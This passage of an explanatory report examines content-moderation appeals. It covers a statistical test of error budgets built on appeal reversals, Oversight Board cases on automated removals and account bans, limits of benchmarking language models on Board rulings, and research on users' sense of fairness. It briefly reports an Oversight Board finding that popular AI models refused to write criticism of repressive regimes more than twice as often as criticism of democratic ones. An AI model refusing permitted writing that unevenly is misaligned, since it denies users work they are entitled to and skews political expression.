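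Appeal records provide only a minimum error rate, such as the 3% in the example of 10,000 removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from November 2026 by three authors at Meta, uses this minimum to test whether a platform has met its own target. The platform declares in advance what share of its removals may be wrong. If successful appeals alone exceed that share, it has missed the target, regardless of who chose to appeal.

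The test applies to one "slice" of moderation at a time, meaning one policy area, market, language, product, model version, type of enforcement and period. For each slice:

- D is the number of removals.
- R is the number of those removals that the platform reversed on appeal.
- F is the number of removals that were wrongful under the policy in force at the time, which nobody knows.
- b is the error budget, the largest share of wrongful removals that the platform says it will accept.

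The method rests on five assumptions, plus another that matters only if the platform also uses an audit sample:

1. Every counted reversal belongs to one of the D removals. If the platform removes a post in December and restores it in January, the reversal counts towards December.
2. No removal counts twice.
3. The second review uses the same evidence, the same policy and the same standard as the first. A post restored because the user supplied new evidence doesn't count.
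4. A reversal means that the removal really did break with the policy.
5. The platform set its budget for this particular set of removals, before it knew the outcomes.

The main proposition follows from the first four:

R ≤ F

Each reversal identifies a different wrongful removal, so there are at least as many wrongful removals as reversals. In practice some reversals will be mistakes or gestures of goodwill, so the paper relaxes the fourth assumption. If ε (epsilon) is the share of reversals that don't reveal a real error, then:

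F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

The platform has therefore missed its target if:

(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

A platform that reverses 300 of 10,000 removals has missed a 2% error budget unless at least a third of those reversals revealed no error. In the paper's own example, a platform with a 3% budget reverses 47,000 of a million removals, so it has missed its target unless at least 36% of the reversals revealed no error. A platform can publish this break-even percentage and let readers judge whether that many reversals could be spurious.

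This test is valid even though the people who appeal are unrepresentative. That is a common reason for dismissing appeals data, and a good reason not to use it as an estimate. If fewer people appeal, R falls and the minimum becomes less informative, but it remains true. The platform can also run the test before all the appeals are in, because later ones can only raise R.

A similar argument gives an upper limit on recall. Every post that a platform leaves up and then removes after a user's report is a violation that it missed at first. If a platform removes a million posts and then another 140,000 after such reports, its recall can't exceed about 88%, even if every removal was correct. This limit holds only if the million includes removals by every system that enforces the rule, which is hard to guarantee on a large platform.

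The test can show that a platform missed its target, but not that the platform met it. If the budget in the example were 5%, the 300 reversals would not show whether the platform had met it. A platform could also avoid failing by granting fewer appeals, which would lower R without correcting any removals. R is also too low when both reviews misread the policy in the same way. Decisions by the outside bodies suggest that platforms uphold many removals they should reverse, but these cases are too few and too selective to show how many.

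The paper proves that comparing reversals with an audit instead is almost useless for detecting bad moderation. Such a comparison might check whether reversals exceed the highest number of wrongful removals consistent with a sampled precision figure. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures it correctly, that limit rises too, so reversals still don't exceed it. They exceed it only if the audit's range missed the true figure or one of the assumptions is false.

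Outsiders can't yet run the test that uses a declared budget, because EU law requires platforms to report accuracy figures for past decisions but not to declare a target. The law also doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could report the share of its decisions that nobody overturned. Reversals couldn't be used to check that figure, because it would come from the same records.

### Why pooling categories breaks the test

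The paper warns against combining categories before running the test. Suppose a platform has an error budget of 3% for each of two policies:

| Policy | Removals | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 90,000 | 900 | 1% |
| Bullying | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Both | 100,000 | 1,700 | 1.7% |

When all removals are counted together, they appear to be within budget, and the failure on bullying is no longer visible. The formula still holds for the total, since wrongful removals add up just as reversals do, but the total doesn't show how often removals for bullying are wrong, which is what matters to someone accused of it.

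Pooling can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the platform relaxed its bullying policy and restored 560 of the 800 posts because of that change. Those 560 reversals don't show that the original removals were wrong. Across both policies, ε is 560 ÷ 1,700, or 33%. Applying that figure to bullying alone suggests that at least 5.4% of removals were wrong, which is well over budget. But ε for bullying is 560 ÷ 800, or 70%, which lowers the minimum to 2.4%, too low to prove a failure.

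The worst mistake is to count reversals from one set of decisions and removals from another. If a platform divides reversals of all its decisions by its automated removals alone, R can exceed F and the test is invalid. According to the paper, this mismatch is the most likely explanation when a platform seems to fail the test, because its records of restored posts may mix successful appeals with bulk corrections. For the same reason, the EU's total of nearly 50 million reversals can't be used to determine whether any particular platform missed a target.

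### Whether people win more appeals against language models

The EU totals also combine decisions by human reviewers, older classifiers and language models. In the example of 10,000 removals, human reviewers might have made 7,500 and a language model 2,500, with a tenth of each group appealed. If the platform reversed 150 removals from each group, the overturn rate would be 20% for human decisions and 60% for the model's. The combined rate would be 30%, the same as if both groups had a 30% rate. The two years of Commission data ended before Meta announced its wider rollout of language models in March 2026, so the totals contain little evidence about those models.

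To show whether users win more often against models, a platform would have to publish the following for each decision, or totals broken down in the same way:

- whether a person, an older classifier or a language model made the decision, and which version of the model and policy it used;
- the policy area, language and date;
- whether the user could appeal, and whether they did;
- whether a person or a model decided the appeal;
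- the outcome, and whether any reversal was due to a mistake, new evidence, a changed policy or goodwill.

It matters who decides the appeal, because a model that reviews its own decisions can have a low overturn rate without being accurate.

The EU's public DSA Transparency Database records moderation decisions but not whether appeals against them succeed. According to the European Commission, it has collected platforms' "statements of reasons" since September 2023. Platforms issue these statements before any appeal, to explain decisions to the affected users. A statement can indicate that a decision was fully automated, but that could mean a keyword filter or a language model. A platform could name the model in a free-text field, but Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, found that platforms seldom fill in even the optional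 fields that already exist.

Tessa and colleagues also describe problems with the information that platforms do enter. In many entries, platforms state only that something broke the terms of service, without naming the rule. The database had no dedicated field for actions against accounts, so platforms had to label these "other" and explain them in free text. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database, and X's records had a similar contradiction. These findings date from June 2025, and platforms may have improved their entries since.

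Facebook's figures on how many automated actions it later reversed in each EU language come closer to what is needed, but they too combine all types of automation and offer no comparison with human decisions. Even complete records would not allow a fair comparison if a platform gave its models the easy cases and its reviewers the hard ones. People might then win fewer appeals against the models even if the models were worse at judging the same post. To make the comparison fair, the platform would have to assign some cases to models and reviewers at random, then have experts recheck a sample of both groups' decisions, including those nobody appealed.

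## Oversight Board cases on automated enforcement

The Oversight Board can ask Meta what its systems did at each step, so the Board's decisions can show how a mistake happened and why the first appeal didn't correct it. Totals of appeals and reversals don't show this, though the decisions cover only a few posts at a time.

### Who can appeal, and what binds Meta

People can appeal to the Board if Meta removed their post, or if they reported someone else's post and Meta left it up. Either way, they must first exhaust Meta's own appeals. Meta can also refer cases to the Board. People who have lost a whole account can't appeal to the Board, because its charter doesn't give it authority over their complaints.

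The Board received almost 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* lists 32 standard decisions, two expedited decisions for urgent situations and 19 summary decisions for 2024, also a total of 53. The Board issues summary decisions when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board selects a case. It gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

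All three types of Oversight Board decision bind Meta, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Meta must also assess whether it can apply a ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The Board's recommendations are only advice, but Meta must respond to them. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives a total of 326 responses by December 2025.

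Meta's response can fall well short of what the Board asked for. In an appendix to that report, Meta lists 30 recommendations about enforcement and counts seven as complete. Meta lists one recommendation about transparency as complete even though it calls it partially implemented. The Board wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of outside researchers and journalists could continue their work with Meta's new research tool, and Meta reports no such survey.

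### A nudity classifier and a breast-cancer post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture about the symptoms of breast cancer for an annual awareness campaign. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. Meta's nudity policy explicitly allowed such images for breast-cancer awareness, but a classifier trained to find nudity in photos removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* notes that Meta's automated systems failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image.

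The user appealed to Meta without success, and the Board couldn't confirm that a person had ever looked at the post. Meta restored it in early December, after the Board had selected the case and the October campaign had ended. Meta then asked the Board to drop the case because it no longer disagreed with the user. The Board refused, because agreeing would let Meta prevent a decision in any case by correcting its mistake first.

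Meta also argued that the Board should judge only the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had removed the post. The Board replied that when removal is fully automatic, the policy is effectively whatever the code enforces. The written policy had an exception for breast-cancer awareness, but the classifier didn't apply it to this post. A language model given the policy as text would at least receive the exception, though it could still misapply it.

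The Board overturned the removal in January 2021. It recommended that Meta tell users when automation has acted against them, offer human review of automated removals under the nudity policy, and regularly audit a random sample of automated removals. It also asked Meta to improve its detection of text in images. Meta did so in July 2021. Its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in 30 days of early 2023 the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta's systems would previously have removed automatically.

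At that rate, the change would affect about 30,000 posts a year, so the Brazilian post was not an isolated case. But Meta doesn't report how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers left up, or how many awareness posts the classifier still removed.

### A police cartoon in a matching bank

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia replied to a post with a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Meta removed the comment 16 months later because the image matched one in a Media Matching Service bank. These banks store digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have already judged, so that Meta's systems can apply the same decision to every copy. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers have to agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so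 either both were wrong or the safeguard didn't work.

According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 210 won. Each successful appeal restored one person's post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger further removals. The number of removals and successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case.

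The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost their appeals. Meta decided on appeal that the cartoon didn't support a criminal organisation but broke the rule against inciting violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. The bank was consistent, but because it treated every copy of the cartoon alike, it repeated one mistake across the platform. A library of precedents such as CaseLaw could spread a wrong decision in a similar way, because it decides new posts by comparing them with old ones.

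After the Board selected the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals of the cartoon, along with any strikes. All these removals were wrong, so the 98% overturn rate was close to the true error rate. But Meta forbade the Board to publish the total number of removals, saying the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 215 appeals came from most of the people affected or a tiny fraction.

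The Board asked Meta to recheck images whose removals users often appeal successfully, limit how long a recheck can take, and publish the banks' error rates by policy. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This feature pauses action on a group of matching images so reviewers can recheck them. It does so after a small number of successful appeals, if these are common enough relative to failed ones. The circuit breaker directly addresses the failure in this case because it uses individual appeals to correct the error for everyone.

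Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one component would be incomplete because later steps in the system may correct earlier errors. That is a fair point about how to interpret the figures, but without them nobody outside Meta can check how well the circuit breaker works.

### Reports and appeals that nobody reviewed

Two cases about AI-generated nude images of women reached the Board because Meta's systems had closed the users' appeals without review. One image, on Instagram, resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it and the image stayed up. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case.

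The other image, on Facebook, resembled an American public figure. Meta's experts had already judged an identical image and added it to a matching bank, so Meta's systems removed this copy automatically. The person who posted it appealed, and Meta's system closed that appeal too. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) overturned Meta's decision on the Indian image and upheld its decision on the American one. Automatic closure can therefore harm people on either side of a dispute, and it did no harm in the American case only because the removal was correct.

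Meta told the Board that its system can close any report, except one about child sexual abuse material, if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and Meta's technology doesn't detect a high likelihood of a violation. The second condition is a weak safeguard, because people often report posts when automation has missed a problem. Meta added the Indian image to a matching bank only after the Board asked why it hadn't. It said that media reports had alerted it to the American image and that there had been none about the Indian one. Private people whose images spread this way can't count on press coverage either.

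The Board said that automatic closure could seriously affect human rights, but it made no recommendation about it because it didn't know enough about how Meta uses it. Its recommendations dealt with the policy's wording, such as replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and with where the rule belongs. Meta has to respond only to recommendations, so it didn't have to give the Board a public answer about automatic closure, the part of the case that matters most for appeals.

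A platform can also decide an appeal without a person reviewing it. During the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza under four of its policies, in every language. One classifier removed a video of a strike in Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), Meta then automatically rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, and no person took part in either decision. The Board overturned the removal.

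### Account bans

In June 2026 the Board issued its first decision on a permanent account ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta referred the case with five of the account's posts, and the Board agreed that Meta was right to remove all five and disable the account. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board also criticised how Meta handles bans in general and stressed that the ruling wasn't a blanket endorsement of Meta's approach.

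One concern is that users can't find out what will get their account disabled. Meta spreads its rules on strikes and on bans for a single grave violation over several pages, which contradict each other. Meta may block a user from creating content for 30 days after five strikes according to one page, and after ten according to another.

The escalating blocks on posting that Meta describes in *Restricting accounts* apply only to Facebook. Meta told the Board that the only penalty short of a ban on Instagram is losing the ability to broadcast live, which is available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. The banned account had received this penalty ten times. A user with fewer followers may have posts removed and get warnings, but otherwise face no penalty before a ban.

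Meta said that it considers factors such as "user behavior and recent activity" when deciding whether a single violation is grave enough. The Board found these factors so broad that different reviewers could reach unjustifiably different results. It also recognised that reviewers who follow rigid criteria will miss real threats, and suggested a more detailed framework that still leaves room for judgment. Giving the decision to a language model wouldn't remove this problem, since the model would have to interpret the same vague factors.

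The Board also worried about the targets of abusive accounts. Meta didn't review the threats promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if it only runs the case through the same automated process again. It wants users to be able to give their reasons in writing and human reviewers to look at borderline cases, especially when a single violation can end an account. This criticism is based on more than 750 public comments rather than on the facts of the case, in which Meta's internal experts decided on the ban and the account holder made no statement to the Board. Many of the comments came from people who had lost accounts and said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these reports anecdotal. Because the case was a pilot,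 the Board offered principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

The Board announced another account case on December 2, 2026, and hasn't decided it yet. In February, Meta disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) states that two users reported the account and a human reviewer found the violation, so the case doesn't involve a machine misreading a rule. The announcement is labeled "User Appeal", but according to its text, Meta referred the case and the account holder never appealed to Meta.

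The case concerns how much a profile alone can reveal about an account's purpose. Meta argues that the photograph would have been an ordinary violation in a post, but that using it as a profile picture signals support for the movement. The Board has said it expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases, so this case could affect Meta's rules more than the pilot did.

### The Board's lessons for automation

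In a September 2024 paper, the Board drew on its cases to recommend that platforms tell people why they removed a post and whether a person or a machine made the decision. It said platforms should let people add context when they appeal, for example that a post was satire or quoted something to condemn it. It also said platforms should test their systems in the languages their users speak and give outside researchers data to check the results.

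Meta already lets people add context when they appeal, such as that they quoted a slur to condemn it. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals over posts removed as hate speech, and about 80% of the people appealing used this new option to explain what they had meant. One in five of those who used it chose "to raise awareness", which works out to more than a million appeals that month.

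The Board doesn't report how many of these people won their appeals, or whether their explanations made a difference. People whose posts did break the rule have a reason to choose a sympathetic explanation, so a million such appeals could involve fewer than a million mistakes. The option to explain a post also makes overturn rates harder to interpret, because when new information leads to a reversal, the first decision may still have been reasonable.

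The paper came out before Meta's shift to language models, which Meta announced in March 2026. The Board's four co-chairs responded within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and might not keep up with sudden crises. They also called for independent oversight, regular audits of how the models perform in practice, and publication of Meta's test results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

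These are sensible demands, but the response includes no test results for the new models, and most of the Board's published cases on automation concern older tools. The Board has tested language models on a different task, writing political criticism. In July 2026 it reported that popular models refused to criticize repressive regimes more than twice as often as more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). A model that often refuses to write such criticism won't necessarily remove it when someone else posts it, but whether it does would be worth testing.

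On October 1, 2026, the Board opened a study of language models in content moderation, with guidance for the whole industry as the intended result. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says that the study will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board invited public comments on six topics, three of which bear on appeals:

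- how platforms should be more open with users about enforcement by language models, including in appeals and reviews;
- how to design these systems, including when they should pass a case to a person;
- how to test and audit them.

Only the first topic in the call for comments mentions appeals by name, and it treats them as a matter of transparency. The call doesn't directly cover whether a model may decide an appeal against its own decision, or how often users should win, though commenters could raise both points. The other topics are how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, how to let models use context without bias or invented facts, and how well they handle less common languages, images, video and audio.

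Confidential access lets the Board see information that no outside researcher can, but it may not be able to publish it. Meta prevented the Board from publishing the number of removals in the cartoon case, and could also object to publishing error rates. If the final report makes claims about Meta's models without figures, readers will have to trust the Board's judgment.

### Failures without rates

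The Board's cases provide strong evidence that particular failures can happen. They are much more detailed than a platform's aggregate figures, and Meta often confirms the facts. In the cartoon case, it fully answered 24 of the Board's 26 questions. Meta also admitted its mistakes over the breast-cancer post, the cartoon and the image of the Indian public figure as soon as the Board selected those cases. None of the three required Meta to resolve a hard question about what the policy meant. Meta could apply its rules correctly once the right people reviewed the posts, which suggests that its ordinary appeals failed more from a lack of attention than a lack of expertise.

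The cases provide almost no evidence of how often such failures happen. Users can bring a case to the Board only after an appeal to Meta has failed, so every case they bring would involve a failed appeal even if Meta corrected 99% of its mistakes on the first appeal. The Board then picks a tiny share of these cases for their importance, so the share it overturns isn't an error rate. The cartoon case is unusual because it includes a count of appeals, but that count covers a single image.

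Language models might avoid some of these failures. Models that can read text in an image would probably recognise the Portuguese words on the breast-cancer post, and they may also do better with coded abuse. In another case from the 2024 paper, Meta left up a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems failed to detect the meaning, although the author's profile included a self-description as transphobic. A model given both the post and the profile would have a good chance of interpreting the post correctly. However, Lu and colleagues found that models are worse at recognising a post's purpose than its content, and many exceptions depend on purpose.

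Better reading wouldn't have prevented the other failures. A matching bank copies whatever decision goes into it, so a language model's mistake would spread just as a reviewer's did. Language models could review the reports and appeals that Meta now closes for lack of time, which would be an improvement. But if the same model makes the first decision and reviews the appeal, the user may be no better off than the person who posted the video from Gaza. The Oversight Board can also comment on failures that no user has brought to it, as it did in its October 2026 statement on elections, but such statements rest on much less investigation than a case.

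### The Board's rulings as a test for language models

The Board's decisions seem well suited to testing language models because each one describes a post, quotes the relevant rules and ends with a reasoned verdict. None of the benchmarks in earlier sections uses them as reference labels. In its call for comments, the Board asks how to test language models but doesn't propose using its own rulings to do so.

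Memorisation would be the main difficulty. The Board publishes its decisions online, often in several languages, and the press reports on many of them, so a model trained on web text has probably seen a good number of the rulings. It could then give the right answer from memory without applying the policy. If a model remembers a share *m* of the rulings and gets a share *a* of the others right, its score will be:

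measured agreement = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that has memorised 60% of the rulings and gets 70% of the rest right would score 88%, but it would get only about 70% right on new posts, which are the ones that matter to users. Memorisation would also hide sensitivity to wording, because a model that recognises a famous case will tend to give the same verdict however the tester phrases the rule.

The rulings a model remembers can also be out of date. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that Meta ended what was in effect a blanket ban on calling certain people "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". A model that relied on a decision made under the ban could wrongly remove a post that the current policy allows.

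Testing only on rulings published after the model's training would avoid most of this, but there are few of them. The Board issued 53 decisions in 2024, and at that rate six months would supply about 26. A model that matched 21 of these would score 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 91%, too wide to separate a good model from a mediocre one. The mix of cases would also distort the score. In 2024, 19 of the decisions were summary decisions, in which Meta had already reversed its original decision. If the prompt included that original decision, a model could get all of these cases right by always contradicting Meta.

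The Board's rulings can differ from what Meta's written policy alone would require. The Board also considers Meta's stated values and international human-rights standards, including whether a removal was proportionate. In one case, Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Board accepted that the removal may have been consistent with a strict application of the bullying policy, but overturned it because Meta had ignored the wider context. If a test used the Board's rulings as the correct answers, a model that followed the written policy exactly could be marked wrong on this case. A fair test would have to score agreement with the policy separately from agreement with the Board.

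Testing models on old cases with changed facts would be more informative than replaying the originals. A tester could delete every reference to cancer from the Brazilian picture and keep the photographs. Judging by the post alone, the exception for breast-cancer awareness would no longer apply, so a model that applies the policy should change its decision, while one that relies on a memorized ruling would probably still leave the post up. Researchers can also record what models decide now about the account in the pending Romanian case and compare those decisions with the Board's ruling when it comes.

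## What people on the receiving end report

Platforms offer appeals partly so that people will accept decisions they dislike. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether this works. They ran a large online experiment on automated moderation decisions that went against users, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decisions, and how much control people felt they had. None of the appeal designs did better than no appeal.

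Participants' appeals suggest a reason. Some people argued that the decision was wrong, but others objected to the goal of moderating content, to automation, or to the inconsistency of the whole system. Reviewing one post again can't answer these broader objections. A user who complains of inconsistency wants to know why someone else's similar post stayed up, and an ordinary appeal doesn't compare the two.

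People with direct experience of moderation also make broader demands. In design workshops held by Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) for *Contestability For Content Moderation*, members of affected communities asked for representation, better communication and compassion. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Carolina Are studied people in fields such as activism, sex work and sex education who had lost posts or accounts on Instagram and TikTok, and found "concerning loopholes" in both platforms' automated appeals. Studies like these are based on people who had run into trouble, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong for such users than of how users in general feel.

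### What makes a decision feel fair

Much of this research draws on the theory of procedural justice, which holds that people judge a decision by how it was made as well as by its outcome. Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, developed the version that *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies to AI. In his version, people care about having a say, neutral treatment, respect and reasons they can understand. The woman whose post quotes a slur to condemn it should therefore mind the post's removal less if she can explain what she meant, if the platform treats similar posts alike, and if the notice tells her which rule she supposedly broke.

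None of this obviously requires a human decision-maker. Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023), in *Online Content Moderation*, reviewed recent studies and concluded that algorithms do not necessarily conflict with people's experience of procedural justice. They argue that platforms that understand how people view algorithms can build a say, an explanation and respectful treatment into an automated process.

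### Who decides, and whether people like the result

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 93 American Facebook users four posts and a decision on each. They attributed one decision to a paid reviewer, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. The researchers randomly chose whether each post had stayed up or come down, so no process made better decisions than another. Participants rated how satisfied they were with each process, how much they trusted it, how fair it was, and whether Facebook should keep using it and give it authority.

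On a scale spanning 20 points, participants rated expert panels 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The differences between paid reviewers and the other three were too small to distinguish from chance. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more. The outcome they found most agreeable raised the rating by about 7.4 points compared with the least agreeable one, roughly four times the gap between expert panels and algorithms.

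People didn't necessarily trust a process because they saw it as impartial. When participants compared the four processes directly, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, but 34% called it the least trustworthy, almost the same share as for paid reviewers. Many said that algorithms follow rules and have no agenda, while others said that they miss nuance and context. Some participants trusted the algorithm only if people could check its decisions.

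The experiment probably overstates how much the outcome matters, because Pan and colleagues deliberately chose posts that divided opinion. Participants were also bystanders who had lost nothing. Only about three of the 93 were Black, although *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research indicating that African-American, transgender and politically conservative users face moderation more often than others.

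Studies disagree about whether people prefer human moderators. *SoK* (2022), a review of moderation research, cites one study in which people found algorithmic moderation more transparent and less biased than human moderation, and another in which they found human moderation fairer and less biased.

A much larger experiment found a strong preference for human decisions, but it studied hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of AI hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers varied each feature of the systems independently to estimate how much it changed the chance of a system being chosen.

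| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
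| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

These job seekers clearly wanted appeals, whereas appeals made no difference to how Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios's participants felt. The two findings are compatible, because Wang and colleagues asked people to choose a system before it had judged them, when a right to appeal is worth having. Vaccaro and her colleagues studied people contesting a decision that had gone against them, and the right may do little to console someone who doubts that the platform will listen. Losing a job opportunity is also more serious than losing most social media posts, which may explain why the job seekers preferred a human more strongly than the participants in Pan and colleagues' study did.

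### Reasons, and what people do after a removal

Job seekers valued a meaningful explanation almost as much as being able to request an evaluation by a human. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which transparent explanations improved trust, but referring users to a platform's general guidelines made moderation seem less fair.

Zhou and colleagues studied what people did after a removal, using 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million Reddit users from 2021 to 2025. Every event included an explanation addressed to the user. The researchers sorted moderators by username into bots, shared team accounts and personal accounts. After a removal by a bot, people were least likely to stop posting and most likely to keep posting without further trouble. They were most likely to stop posting after a removal by a shared team account.

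This is weak evidence that people find bots fairer. Bots are better suited to plain violations, such as a badly formatted title, which a user can easily fix. The study also counts people as complying unless they post much less or have an unusually large share of later posts removed. Someone who broke no rule, lost a post to a keyword filter and carried on as before would count as compliant.

Long explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. However, only 33 of the 480 tested effects of an explanation's wording remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

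None of these experiments had people contest a language model's reading of a written policy. Pan and colleagues described older automated systems, and it's impossible to tell from the usernames in Zhou and colleagues' study what software a bot runs. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) comes closer. It uses language models to help people report illegal posts and has a scale for rating how clear and persuasive an explanation is. But those people are complaining about someone else's post, and a persuasive explanation may not be based on the policy, as Meta's researchers found when they trained models to moderate.

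### What a closed account looks like from outside

In September 2026, Meta closed a Toronto woman's 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. Jasmine Ault told The Canadian Press that she couldn't reach a human at Meta, only chatbots that couldn't resolve the problem, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). CBC News, which also interviewed her, reported that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and told her that she couldn't appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). In that account, Meta said only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" and never named a rule.

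These reports don't establish whether Ault had broken a rule. Even if she had, the procedure failed her, because she couldn't dispute an accusation that Meta hadn't specified. The speed of the reply is weaker evidence of a failure, since a person can check a single post in a few minutes. A long wait doesn't guarantee a careful review either. CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* describes a Calgary DJ who had waited about 130 days for an answer to his appeal.

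In March 2026, Meta accused Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, of fraud and deception. It marked the couple's accounts, which had almost a million followers, for deletion, then rejected her appeal and ruled out another review, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation. Hanson knew the category of her supposed offence but not what she had done wrong.

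Meta told the newspaper that its older AI tools had closed all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases provide little evidence of how well language models apply a policy. They are more useful for understanding appeals, because a user who can't get a mistake reviewed has the same problem whichever system made it.

Human review doesn't always correct a wrongful ban. In 2025, the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that Instagram had wrongly accused a user named Ryan of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understood that a human moderator rechecked the case and upheld the ban, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. Instagram later restored the account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again. Ryan said he felt isolated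 and feared a visit from the police. Instagram never told him, or any of the other banned users in the BBC's report, which post had allegedly broken the rules.

For other people, contact from a journalist worked better than an appeal. Meta restored some accounts after The New York Times raised them, and restored a Canadian businesswoman's a day after the BBC asked about her, according to the BBC's *'There is a problem'*. She said the suspension had cost her income. Meta also admitted several mistakes after the Oversight Board selected the cases, but people don't get this second chance unless a newspaper or the Board takes an interest.

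Giving chatbots the power to restore accounts would help some of these people, but attackers could exploit it. In May 2026, hackers used a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to the same Chinese summary. Someone locked out of an account and someone trying to steal it may make the same request, so a quick recovery process needs a reliable way to check who is asking.

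Press reports can't show how often accounts are wrongly closed. Oversight Board member Michael McConnell says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. If the number were two billion and only one closure in 100,000 were wrong, 20,000 people a year would have a story like Hanson's. A much higher error rate would produce similar news articles, since reporters cover only a few cases. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals and more information about bans, but signatures don't measure error rates, and the group behind the petition offers account-recovery services.

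### Whether an appeal satisfies people or corrects mistakes

An appeal could make people feel better without correcting anything. According to Wang and colleagues, Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 that having a say made a decision seem fairer even when people spoke too late to change it.

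Wang and colleagues' main result supports the same conclusion. The value job seekers placed on an appeal changed by less than 3 points whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, the difference should have been much larger. In the table, a reduction of 20 percentage points in wrongful rejections was worth 28.5 points, so an appeal would have to reverse about 55% of wrongful rejections to be worth its average of 15.6 points. It would then be worth about 8 points at the 10% error rate and about 23 points at the 30% rate.

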